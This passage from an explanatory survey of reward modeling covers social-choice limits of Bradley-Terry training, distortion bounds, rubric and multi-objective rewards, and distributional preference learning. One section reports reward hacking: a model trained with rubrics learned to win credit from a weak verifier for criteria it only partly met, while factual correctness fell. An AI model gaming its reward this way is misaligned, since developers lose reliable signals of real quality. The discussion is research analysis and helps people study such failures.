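Suppose two-thirds of raters value detail and warmth equally and rank the responses A, B, C. The other third care only about having less detail and rank them C, B, A. A wins two-thirds of its comparisons, B half and C one-third, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Detail is evenly spaced too, so the model can produce these scores by giving detail a weight of 0.47 and warmth a weight of 0. A positive weight on warmth would widen the gap between B and C but not the gap between A and B.

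Suppose each response also has a near-copy with 0.01 less detail, and the copy of C, called C′, also has 0.02 more warmth. Every rater prefers C′ to C, the majority because it gains more warmth than it loses in detail, and the minority because it has less detail. But the copies barely change the fitted weights, which are now about 0.46 for detail and 0.02 for warmth, so C′ scores lower than C.

The difference is only 0.004, but the same weights apply to much larger changes. Every rater would also prefer a response with 1 less detail and 2 more warmth than C, but the reward model would score it about 0.4 lower. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model in a direction that every rater dislikes. The mistake barely increases the training loss, because the only comparison that could reveal it is between two almost identical responses, and any reasonable weights would predict a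 nearly even split between them.

Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a broad family of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. These losses also fail a majority condition, which requires the fitted scores to match the majority verdicts whenever those verdicts form a consistent ranking that linear scores can produce. The fitted scores in the example violate this condition. Training on only the majority's verdict for each pair satisfies the majority condition but not the Pareto condition. No rule that produces linear scores from majority verdicts alone can guarantee both.

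Their own solution adapts the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. It first discards every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Using only the remaining rankings, it then fills the places one at a time, choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that linear scores can put there. This meets both conditions, but it requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and it replaces ordinary training with a series of small optimisation problems.

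### Bigger models and different data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, kept the training loss unchanged and asked whether a more flexible model or better-chosen comparisons would solve the problem. A more flexible model isn't enough, because the Pareto condition can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two, and suitably bounded weights.

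In these results, the number of responses can grow with the size of the model. The construction for polynomials of degree *d* uses d(d+1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. So the theorems show that a model of any fixed size will fail on some dataset, but not that a large reward model will fail on a typical one.

Hollender and Kraiczy also explain why the failure happens. Disagreement among raters limits how large the weights can grow, because training penalizes large score gaps when many raters prefer the lower-scored response. Training then uses the limited weight to fit the comparisons that are most common or whose responses differ most. If we impose such a limit directly, the failure can happen with only one rater. Suppose the rater cares mostly about warmth, but in the comparisons with the largest differences, the responses differ mainly in detail. The model will put nearly all its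 weight on detail and can misrank two responses that differ slightly in warmth.

Changing the comparison data could help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear scores meet the Pareto condition if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space equally and the two responses in each pair always differ by the same amount. The guarantee extends to pairs that no one compared, but the majority condition can still fail. No one could collect data that meets these requirements exactly, but a developer could get closer by choosing or reweighting pairs.

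How much the Pareto condition matters depends on who the "voters" are. A large group of raters will rarely be unanimous, so the condition seldom applies. Hollender and Kraiczy instead treat principles as voters, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where written principles guide the comparisons. With only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity is common, and it would be embarrassing if a reward model scored a response higher than one that was better on all three.

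Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reach a more favourable conclusion about majorities. They assume that the model can give each response any score and that exactly one rater judges each pair. Each response then wins either 0% or 100% of its comparisons with any given opponent, so ranking by share of wins is the same as ranking by number of opponents beaten. If one response beats all the others, it gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice.

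The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person's verdict. In the example with 55% and 45%, most people prefer A to both B and C. If a different random rater judges each pair, A wins both of its comparisons in only 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30% of datasets, B wins both of its comparisons in 45%, and the remaining 25% contain a cycle. Training follows the recorded verdicts, which often don't match what most people want.

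Xiao and colleagues also show that the Pareto condition can fail in this setting. Verdicts for A over B, B over C and C over A lead to equal scores, even though every recorded comparison of A and B favours A. When several people rank all the responses, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority's verdict for each pair. If the scores are unrestricted, this method reproduces the Copeland rule and meets both conditions.

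The results differ because they make different assumptions about the scores, the data and the labels:

| Scores | Comparisons | Labels | Pareto | Majority ranking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | All pairs, by all raters | Every verdict | Yes | No | Xiao and colleagues |
| Any | All pairs, by all raters | Majority verdict | Yes | Yes | Xiao and colleagues |
| Any | All pairs, one rater each | Every verdict | No | Yes, for recorded verdicts | Xiao and colleagues |
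| Linear | All pairs, by all raters | Every verdict | No | No | Ge and colleagues |
| Linear | All pairs, by all raters | Majority verdict | No | Yes | Ge and colleagues |
| Polynomial of fixed degree | All pairs, by all raters | Every verdict | No | No | Hollender and Kraiczy |
| Linear | All directions equally, same distance | Every verdict | Yes | No | Hollender and Kraiczy |

"No" means only that at least one dataset breaks the condition. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and none of these papers measures how often trained reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

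Following majorities isn't always desirable either. In the 55–45 example, training on majority verdicts puts A first, even if B is worth far more on average.

### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse off people can be when a developer has only their comparisons. It uses distortion, a concept from voting research. Distortion is the average utility of the best possible model divided by that of the model training produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility could be half of what was possible.

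In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with β times their utilities as the scores. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone picks a response with utility 1 over a response with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time.

Even with unlimited data, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

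(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. The proof uses a minority with a strong need. At β = 5, about 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A, but the majority picks the alternative only 62% of the time, so every comparison splits about evenly. A method can therefore only guess which response is A, and with many responses it will probably guess wrong. A's average utility is 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 average of each other response.

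For large β, the bounds are approximately:

| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model or DPO | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |
| Nash methods | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Nash methods train on comparisons without a score and look for a mix of responses that wins at least half its comparisons against any alternative. Because the alternatives include the best possible model, this limits how much worse the mix's average utility can be.

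Reward models do much worse when training must keep the language model close to its starting point, as it usually does. Suppose β is 5, and 97% of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If C appears 200 times as often as A or B in the training data, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. B beats C 3.6% of the time, mostly because of the 3% who value only B, while A beats C 3.2% of the time. B therefore gets a higher score than A, although A wins 71% of direct comparisons between the two.

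This would be harmless if the language model could write C. But if the starting model almost never writes C, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to, the choice is between A and B. The reward model ranks B higher, even though B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19. The example relies on training data that is very different from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match, as they roughly do when raters compare the model's own responses.

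These are worst cases, and they depend on the strong assumption that β is the same for everyone, so a utility gap of 0.1 makes every person equally reliable in choosing. This assumption supplies the common unit that Harsanyi's theorem leaves out, and it may be wrong, as the spelling example showed. As β grows, people almost always choose the option they prefer, so their choices reveal less about how much they care and the distortion gets worse.

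A developer can avoid some of the loss by giving different users different responses. If half of users value only A and half value only B, any fixed mix of the two is worth 0.5 on average, while giving each user their favourite is worth 1. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that is told which groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings. They achieve the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the limit on drift allows the model to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

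A test of this approach used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings for measuring the result. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a Nash method that ignored groups. Coffee is an easy case because nobody is harmed if a stranger drinks a different kind. The approach can't help when group membership is unrelated to what a person needs.

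### Asking how much better a response is

Developers could ask people how much they care about each choice, which comparisons leave out. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem supports this. In the proof, one language model is better on a first prompt and another is better on a second. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they would produce identical comparison data, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Any algorithm that uses only this data must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

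Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimising one preference, the developer's, rather than combining several people's. Their proof therefore involves no disagreement between raters, and it shows that comparisons provide too little information even for a single, perfectly coherent person whose preferences cover more than one prompt.

One alternative is to train the scores so that the gap between two responses matches the dollar amount raters would pay to get one instead of the other. If raters answer for every pair, this always finds the most preferred model, provided that a given rater values a dollar the same wherever it is spent.

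They tested the idea in three ways. In the most direct test, raters compared pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge each model as a whole. Training with dollar amounts favoured a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The dollar version was right in 92% of these and DPO in 33%. (Cases where the rater liked both models equally count as right for both.)

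In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the true values, training on the size of each gap led to 50% higher average reward than DPO. This gain is less surprising because the method trained on the same values that the researchers used to measure success.

With real dollar amounts and a full-sized training run, the dollar version produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and DPO did so 51.1% of the time. When each case was weighted by what raters would pay, the dollar version led by 56.7% to 52.8%. DPO led on matters of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. As intended, the dollar amounts shifted training towards the cases people cared about most, but they didn't make the model better overall at telling which response people prefer.

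Money is a poor common unit for people with different incomes, because a rich rater may offer $10 for an improvement they care about less than a poor rater cares about one they value at $1. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's own standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care. A rater who needs good medical advice and one who is only browsing would have the same influence. This hardly matters if the score represents a single developer's preference. But combining people's preferences requires deciding how much weight each person gets, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, and dividing by the standard deviation sets those weights without justifying them.

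### Are raters voters?

Asking for a fair combination assumes that raters are expressing preferences that should each count. They may instead be trying to measure the same thing, such as whether an explanation is correct and clear. Ge and colleagues accept that fitting a Bradley-Terry model makes sense if disagreements are errors in judging a common truth, and argue for voting conditions only where people have legitimately different values.

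Suppose raters are applying the same standard and make independent mistakes. If each identifies the better response 70% of the time, a majority of nine will be right about 90% of the time. Outvoting a rater's mistake is not unfair to that rater. The conditions from voting theory also lose some of their appeal, because a unanimous panel can be wrong. If every rater overlooks a dangerous error, a reward model that ranks the responses differently might serve users better.

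Raters' errors aren't independent. Many people favor longer responses, and adding more raters who do so makes the pooled verdict more certain but not more accurate. Much of the disagreement is also about length, formatting and how to interpret an unclear request, and there may be no common standard for these. Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF research has focused on predicting judgments of new responses and neglected how to combine raters who disagree, which is reasonable only if the disagreements don't mean much.

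A developer can partly check whether raters disagree because some are mistaken or because their tastes or values differ. Disagreements that disappear when raters have more time or can look up the facts were probably errors, while those that persist when the same people judge again are more likely to reflect taste or values. The cause will vary between prompts and even within one response, where raters may disagree about accuracy because some are mistaken and about tone because they prefer different styles.

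Developers can also create a common standard by writing detailed instructions for raters. This makes it more accurate to treat raters as measuring instruments, and it avoids Arrow's problem because there is only one preference to represent. But that preference is the developer's, and users who would have written different instructions have no say in it.

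## Would one score per criterion do better?

Even when all raters follow the same instructions, one response may be more accurate and another kinder. Using a single score requires deciding in advance how to resolve every such conflict. Separate scores for accuracy, kindness and safety would postpone that decision, and some philosophers argue that it sometimes has no right answer.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

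The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument, and it applies to responses too. Suppose someone asks for help after their father's cancer diagnosis. Response A explains the treatments accurately but bluntly, while response B says less about them but offers comfort. A rater judges that neither is better. Response A+ is A with one more useful fact, so the rater prefers it to A, but still doesn't think it is better than B. No scores can match these judgments. A and B would need equal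 scores, because neither is better, but A+ would have to score higher than A without scoring higher than B.

The same pattern can appear in percentages if nearly everyone prefers A+ to A but raters split almost evenly when they compare B with either one. No Bradley-Terry scores fit such percentages, but this wouldn't prove that A and B are incomparable. The poem with a spelling error produced the same kind of misfit even though every rater had a definite preference.

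Some philosophers reply that one of the two options is better and we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think the comparison is vague. "Bald" has borderline cases that no count of hairs would settle, and "better" may have them too. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't show whether two options are incomparable or only vaguely comparable.

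Chang thinks such options are comparable, but by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang argues that a small change of one kind can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Her assumption about small changes is the weak point, because many steps that don't matter individually can add up, as they did for the coffee drinker and the lumps of sugar. Boot sides with Raz and takes the small-improvement argument as evidence of real incomparability.

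For reward models, it matters whether more information would let a rater rank A and B. If it would, a correct score exists, and raters need time or help to find it. On the other views, a careful and fully informed rater could still be unable to rank them, so a score that puts one first adds a ranking the rater doesn't have.

### A set of utilities

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and looked for a single utility that agrees with every preference a person does have. Such a utility also ranks the pairs that the person can't compare, and its numbers don't show which pairs those are. In 1964, Aumann corrected one of the paper's theorems by adding a condition it needed.

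Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, keep this information by using a set of utilities. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when

average of u under p ≥ average of u under q, for every utility u in the set

If the utilities disagree, the person can't compare the lotteries. Dubra and colleagues prove that, for transitive preferences, such a set of utilities exists if and only if the preferences meet the independence condition and a slightly stronger form of continuity. The proof covers any finite set of responses and many infinite ones.

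Suppose the set contains two utilities, accuracy and comfort, and response A scores (3, 1), B scores (1, 3) and A+ scores (3.1, 1). A+ is better than A, but neither is better or worse than B, just as the rater judged. Requiring the utilities to agree also can't create a cycle, whereas choosing the option that wins on more criteria can.

A set of utilities can sometimes rank two models even when it can't rank their responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle from Caspar Hare about two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives A+ on heads and B+, a slightly improved B, on tails. The second gives B on heads and A on tails. The two results are incomparable whichever way the coin lands, so it is hard to name a case in which the first gamble does better. But the first gamble always gives an improved response. If B+ is worth (1, 3.1), the first gamble averages 2.05 on both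 utilities and the second averages 2, so the first is better.

A developer with incomplete preferences still has to be careful when making a series of choices. Amartya Sen defended the principle that it is enough to choose an option that isn't worse than any other. Suppose a developer replaces a model whenever the new one isn't worse. A model that scores (3, 1) on two criteria could be replaced by one that scores (1, 3), and that one by a model that scores (2.9, 1). Each replacement is acceptable by itself, but the last model is worse than the first. The developer can prevent this by choosing weights and keeping them. With equal weights, the models total 4, 4 and 3.9, so the developer would refuse the last replacement. A fixed score is therefore useful even when it ranks options that people's preferences leave unranked.

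### From grades to a reward

A multi-objective reward model predicts several grades for each response. It usually works in four steps:

1. Raters grade responses on each criterion separately, or say which of two responses is better on that criterion.
2. A language model converts the prompt and response into a representation.
3. For each criterion, a separate output "head" calculates a predicted grade from the representation.
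4. A rule combines the grades into a reward for training.

Three early systems cover most of the design choices. Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset (2023) supplied separate grades for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM (2024) added a small network that uses the prompt to set each criterion's weight. Safe RLHF (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then used the harm scores to enforce a limit on harm.

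Weights that depend on the prompt can change which response scores higher. Suppose response A has grades of 4 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and response B has 3 and 4. If someone asks about a drug dose and accuracy gets 80% of the weight, A scores 3.6 and B scores 3.2. If someone asks for help with a condolence letter and accuracy gets 30%, A scores 2.6 and B scores 3.7.

The result is still one score for each response to a prompt. An ordinary reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle learn the same scores. The separate grades make it easier to see why a response scored well and to change the weights without retraining everything.

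### Rubrics and their gaps

Recent systems often use rubrics instead of trained heads. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the general method as a weighted sum of the judgments on each criterion. Some systems apply the same principles to every prompt, while others write new criteria for each one. Yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques are more informative but hard to turn into a number.

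In one test, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-chosen criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. On held-out prompts, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and responses became a third shorter.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got less encouraging results with medical and science questions. A language model called the verifier checked each response during training, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit. With a weaker verifier, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. This verifier often gave full credit when a response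 met only part of a criterion or merely implied something the criterion required it to state. With a better verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better verifier didn't solve the whole problem. The three judges preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

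Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were poorly balanced. Criteria that ask a response to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require claims to be true, or forbid something, carried 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be misleading or bloated. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and no people judged the responses. Still, it points to an advantage of a score learned from comparisons of whole responses. Raters can penalise a fault that no criterion covers, which no method of combining per-criterion grades can do.

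### What fixed weights can't choose

Even a complete list of accurate grades leaves the problem of combining them. Suppose three responses have these grades for helpfulness and safety:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Here w is the weight on helpfulness, from 0 to 1. As in Vamplew and colleagues' argument, the balanced response, C, doesn't win under a weighted sum for any value of w, but it does win if each response is scored by its lowest grade. To win under a weighted sum, C would need grades above 0.5.

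The reason for the weighted sum's result is that a model that tosses a coin between A and B averages 0.5 on both criteria, which is more than C achieves on either. If helpfulness and safety are the two utilities in a set, the coin toss is better than C. But half the users would get a completely unsafe response and the other half a completely unhelpful one. Someone who cares about the average should accept the coin toss, and someone who wants each response to be acceptable should prefer C.

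Taking the minimum grade can favor either C or the coin toss, depending on when the developer does it. If a reward model takes the minimum for each response, a model that always writes C averages 0.45 and the coin toss averages 0. If the developer first averages each criterion's grade over all responses and then takes the minimum, C gets 0.45 and the coin toss gets 0.5. A reward model that scores one response at a time can only use the first method.

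The minimum of a response's grades is one number, so the language model still trains on a single score. The same is true of any fixed rule that combines the grades into a number. Grading each criterion separately may produce a better score, however.

More elaborate rules can still help. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, have a language model compare eight responses in pairs on each of three to five criteria. Each response then has a win rate for each criterion. The method combines the best win rates in the group into an ideal profile and the worst into an anti-ideal one, and calculates

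reward = distance from the worst / (distance from the worst + distance from the best)

It also gives less weight to criteria that produce similar win rates, so that it doesn't count the same quality twice. Training on this reward led to an average of 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for training on a weighted average of the same win rates with the same weights. In one group, the weighted average ranked the first response above the third (0.670 to 0.623), but the distance rule ranked the third higher (0.669 to 0.607).

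Comparing responses mattered more than the distance rule. When the judge graded each response alone and the rest of the method stayed the same, the benchmark average fell to 57.9. The comparisons take a lot of computation, though, since eight responses and four criteria require 112 judgments. Shen and colleagues also used the same language model as judge in training and testing, so some of the gain may come from fitting that judge's biases.

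The distance rule doesn't always favour balanced responses either. If A, B and C in the table were the whole group, their win rates would be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and with equal weights all three would get a reward of 0.5. The same would happen if C's grades were 0.95 and 0.95, because win rates depend only on how the responses rank on each criterion. The reward also depends on which other responses the model wrote, so the same response could get a different reward in another group.

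In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort medical criteria into five groups, including accuracy, completeness and communication, and train on one group at a time. This beat training on a fixed weighted average at all four model sizes. The largest model scored 0.788 with alternation and 0.762 without it, and the smallest scored 0.576 with it and 0.556 without it.

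Lan and colleagues attribute their result to averaging, which they say shrinks the differences between responses. The combined reward had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. This can't be the full explanation, because the training algorithm divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels a uniform loss of spread. They also judged success by one overall score, so their result concerns how best to raise a single number. In this case, training on its parts in turn raised it more than training on the total.

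### Weights, limits and visible trade-offs

Separate grades have an advantage over a single score when the rule for combining them changes. For example, users may weight the criteria differently, and a developer who knows each user's weights can send each one the response that suits them. But those weights are hard to find. Chen and colleagues' estimates for individuals were barely stable from one half of each person's conversations to the other. A developer may also refuse to let users reduce the weight on safety.

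Separate scores also help a developer enforce limits. In the earlier example of a 1% limit on harmful responses, no fixed penalty for harm could make the developer's preferred mixture of two models score higher than every other mixture. A method like Safe RLHF's instead raises the penalty while the system exceeds its limit and lowers it when the system is below the limit. The language model still trains on one number at any moment, but the developer needs separate measures of helpfulness and harm to adjust the penalty. In the example, the penalty would settle around the level where all mixtures tie, and the limit would determine which mixture to use.

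Separate grades can also help a developer notice that a new model is more complete but less accurate, provided the grades are right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' explanations of which response they preferred with criticisms that people had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response for a poor reason at a rate of 26%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a rate of 34%. A reward model could likewise produce a good total from grades that don't measure the criteria they're named for.

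### Are the criteria really separate?

Jahan and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of nine grades, one per criterion, to people's choices between long answers. It predicted those choices about as well as language models did. The fitted model is a Bradley-Terry model that uses the weighted sum as its score. Giving GPT-4o, the most accurate of the language models, definitions of the nine criteria raised its accuracy only from 69.4% to 69.8%.

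The fitted weights are not what a developer would choose:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

About 70% of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where many voters can't check the facts, so a low weight on factuality is not surprising. The low weight may also reflect a poor automatic measure of factuality. Weights that predict people's choices can therefore be bad for training.

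The negative weight on relevance describes the effect of a higher relevance grade when the other eight grades stay the same, so it doesn't mean that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that very detailed answers get high relevance grades but put readers off. Another possibility is that relevance overlaps with coherence and completeness, in which case the method can't cleanly separate their effects.

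Human ratings of different qualities overlap a great deal. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with seven models. Ratings of response quality and task effectiveness had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together. Naturalness was the most independent quality, and its correlation with understanding was the lowest in the data, at 0.52. If every pair of the four qualities had a correlation of 0.52, a single common factor would account for 64% of the variation in the ratings. When ratings were averaged for each model, every quality had a correlation of at least 0.95 with overall satisfaction.

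These figures support using a single score, at least for ranking models that differ widely. They may make a single score look better than it is, because a person who enjoyed a conversation might rate everything about it highly. The sample of seven models is also very small.

Criteria that are correlated in existing responses also may not stay correlated during training. Good writers may tend to be both complete and concise, but a language model rewarded for completeness can just write more. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, completeness rose while conciseness fell by almost three points out of seven. A developer who had stopped grading conciseness because it seemed redundant would have missed the change.

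## Would a distribution of scores do better?

Scoring each criterion separately still gives a response the same warmth or accuracy grade for every user. A reward model can instead give each response a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible score. It could then distinguish a response that everyone finds passable from one that half of people love and half hate. But a wide distribution can also mean that the model has too little data to score the response reliably.

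### Uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose a reward model gives two responses the same distribution of scores, an even chance of 0 or 10. The first response recommends a dose of a rare drug. Any pharmacist could tell whether the dose is right, but the model can't predict this because its training data contained nothing similar. The second is a sarcastic reply to a user's poem. Half of people enjoy the reply and half find it insulting.

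Both responses average 5, but they call for different actions. A pharmacist's check would settle the drug advice's score at 0 or 10, so the developer should withhold that response until someone has checked it. Asking more people about the sarcastic reply would only confirm the even split, so the developer needs to know who is asking. If each response went to a million people, there is an even chance that all of them would get a wrong dose from the drug advice, while about half a million would dislike the sarcastic reply.

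Researchers often call a model's own uncertainty "epistemic" and the variation that more data can't remove "aleatoric", but usage varies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) classes disagreement among raters as aleatoric, while *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses "epistemic" for data on which experts persistently disagree. The first paper measures the two separately. It measures epistemic uncertainty by how far the estimates of several trained networks diverge, and aleatoric uncertainty by how far several people's ratings of the same thing diverge.

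A model's confidence is a poor substitute for measuring human disagreement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that, in content moderation, the spread of a model's answers to related sub-questions revealed human disagreement that its confidence in a single answer did not.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues that when experts keep disagreeing, the correct training target is the distribution of their labels. That is convincing for lasting disagreement, but raters also contradict themselves, and the distribution includes that inconsistency too.

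### Distributional preference learning

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to deal with the hidden context that makes a pooled score follow the Borda count. The method estimates how a response's value varies with that context, so its distributions can stay wide even with unlimited data.

Comparisons can reveal a spread in how much people value a response. Suppose four responses are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to everyone. Response D is worth 2.5 to everyone, while response E is worth 0 to half of people and 5 to the other half. D always beats the two worst of the four and always loses to the two best. E wins half its comparisons with each of the four. A single pooled score would rank D and E equal because each wins half its comparisons overall, but their win rates against the individual responses differ.

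The method has two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of raters should prefer A. If both standard deviations are 2, only 64% should.

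The categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. To predict the probability that A is preferred to B, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which A scores higher, counting ties as half. Its distribution for response E can have two peaks, unlike a bell curve. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons with the usual loss.

Both formulas draw the two scores independently, as if a different person judged each response. Suppose a response is worth 0 to half of people and 10 to the rest, and an improved version is worth 1 point more to everyone. Everyone prefers the improved version, but the categorical formula predicts that only 75% will. To fit this unanimous preference, training has to understate the spread of scores or overstate the improvement.

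To avoid responses that some raters find very bad, a developer can rank responses by a low quantile instead of the mean. A response has a 1% chance of scoring below its 0.01 quantile. If the scores follow a bell curve, this quantile is the mean minus about 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 0.01 quantile of −2.65. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 0.01 quantile of −0.16, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

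Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the HH-RLHF data, which mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Method | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

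Without the quantile, both versions did worse on jailbreaks than a single score, so the benefit came from the cautious ranking. The test used pairs of existing responses, so a chatbot trained on these scores might behave differently.

The distributions also showed that the data mixed two goals. The researchers calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between responses' means rather than from the spread within each response. With the mean-and-variance version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

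A less obvious problem with ranking by a low quantile is that the result depends on where each person's scale starts. In the college admissions example, including information about the Pell Grant was worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest, compared with 0 for leaving it out. Leaving it out ranks higher by a low quantile, because 0 is better than −1. But we can't tell from comparisons which starting point is right, so we could equally set the value of including the information at 0 for everyone. Leaving it out is then worth 1 to most users and −20 to the rest, so including it ranks higher. Nobody's preferences have changed, and including the information is better by 3.2 on average in both cases.

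### Fixing the scale

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines a related ambiguity in the mean-and-variance version. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Neither change affects how a low quantile ranks the responses to one prompt. But the scale could differ between prompts, just as the zero point of ordinary scores can, so a wider spread wouldn't necessarily mean a more contested prompt.

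Having few responses per prompt makes this worse. Three responses have three means and three standard deviations. Fixing the zero point and the scale leaves four free numbers, but there are only three pairwise preference probabilities to determine them. With typical training data, a model therefore has to estimate the standard deviations by generalising across similar responses.

Fang and colleagues add two quality thresholds and ask whether each response exceeds them. The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds are always enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of a response's score. Suppose "acceptable" is set at 0 and "good" at 1. If a response has an 84% chance of being acceptable and a 50% chance of being good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the chances are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 4.

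The method improved results on four datasets with divided preferences. But to produce the threshold labels, another reward model or a judge gave each response a single score, which was then divided into three levels. These labels don't record how people disagreed about a response, so the spread they help determine may largely reflect how hard the label is to predict.

### Ratings and peaks

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as a distribution of ratings. It treats a wide distribution as a sign of low confidence and several peaks as a sign of disagreement among raters. But the drug advice could produce two peaks as easily as the sarcastic reply could.

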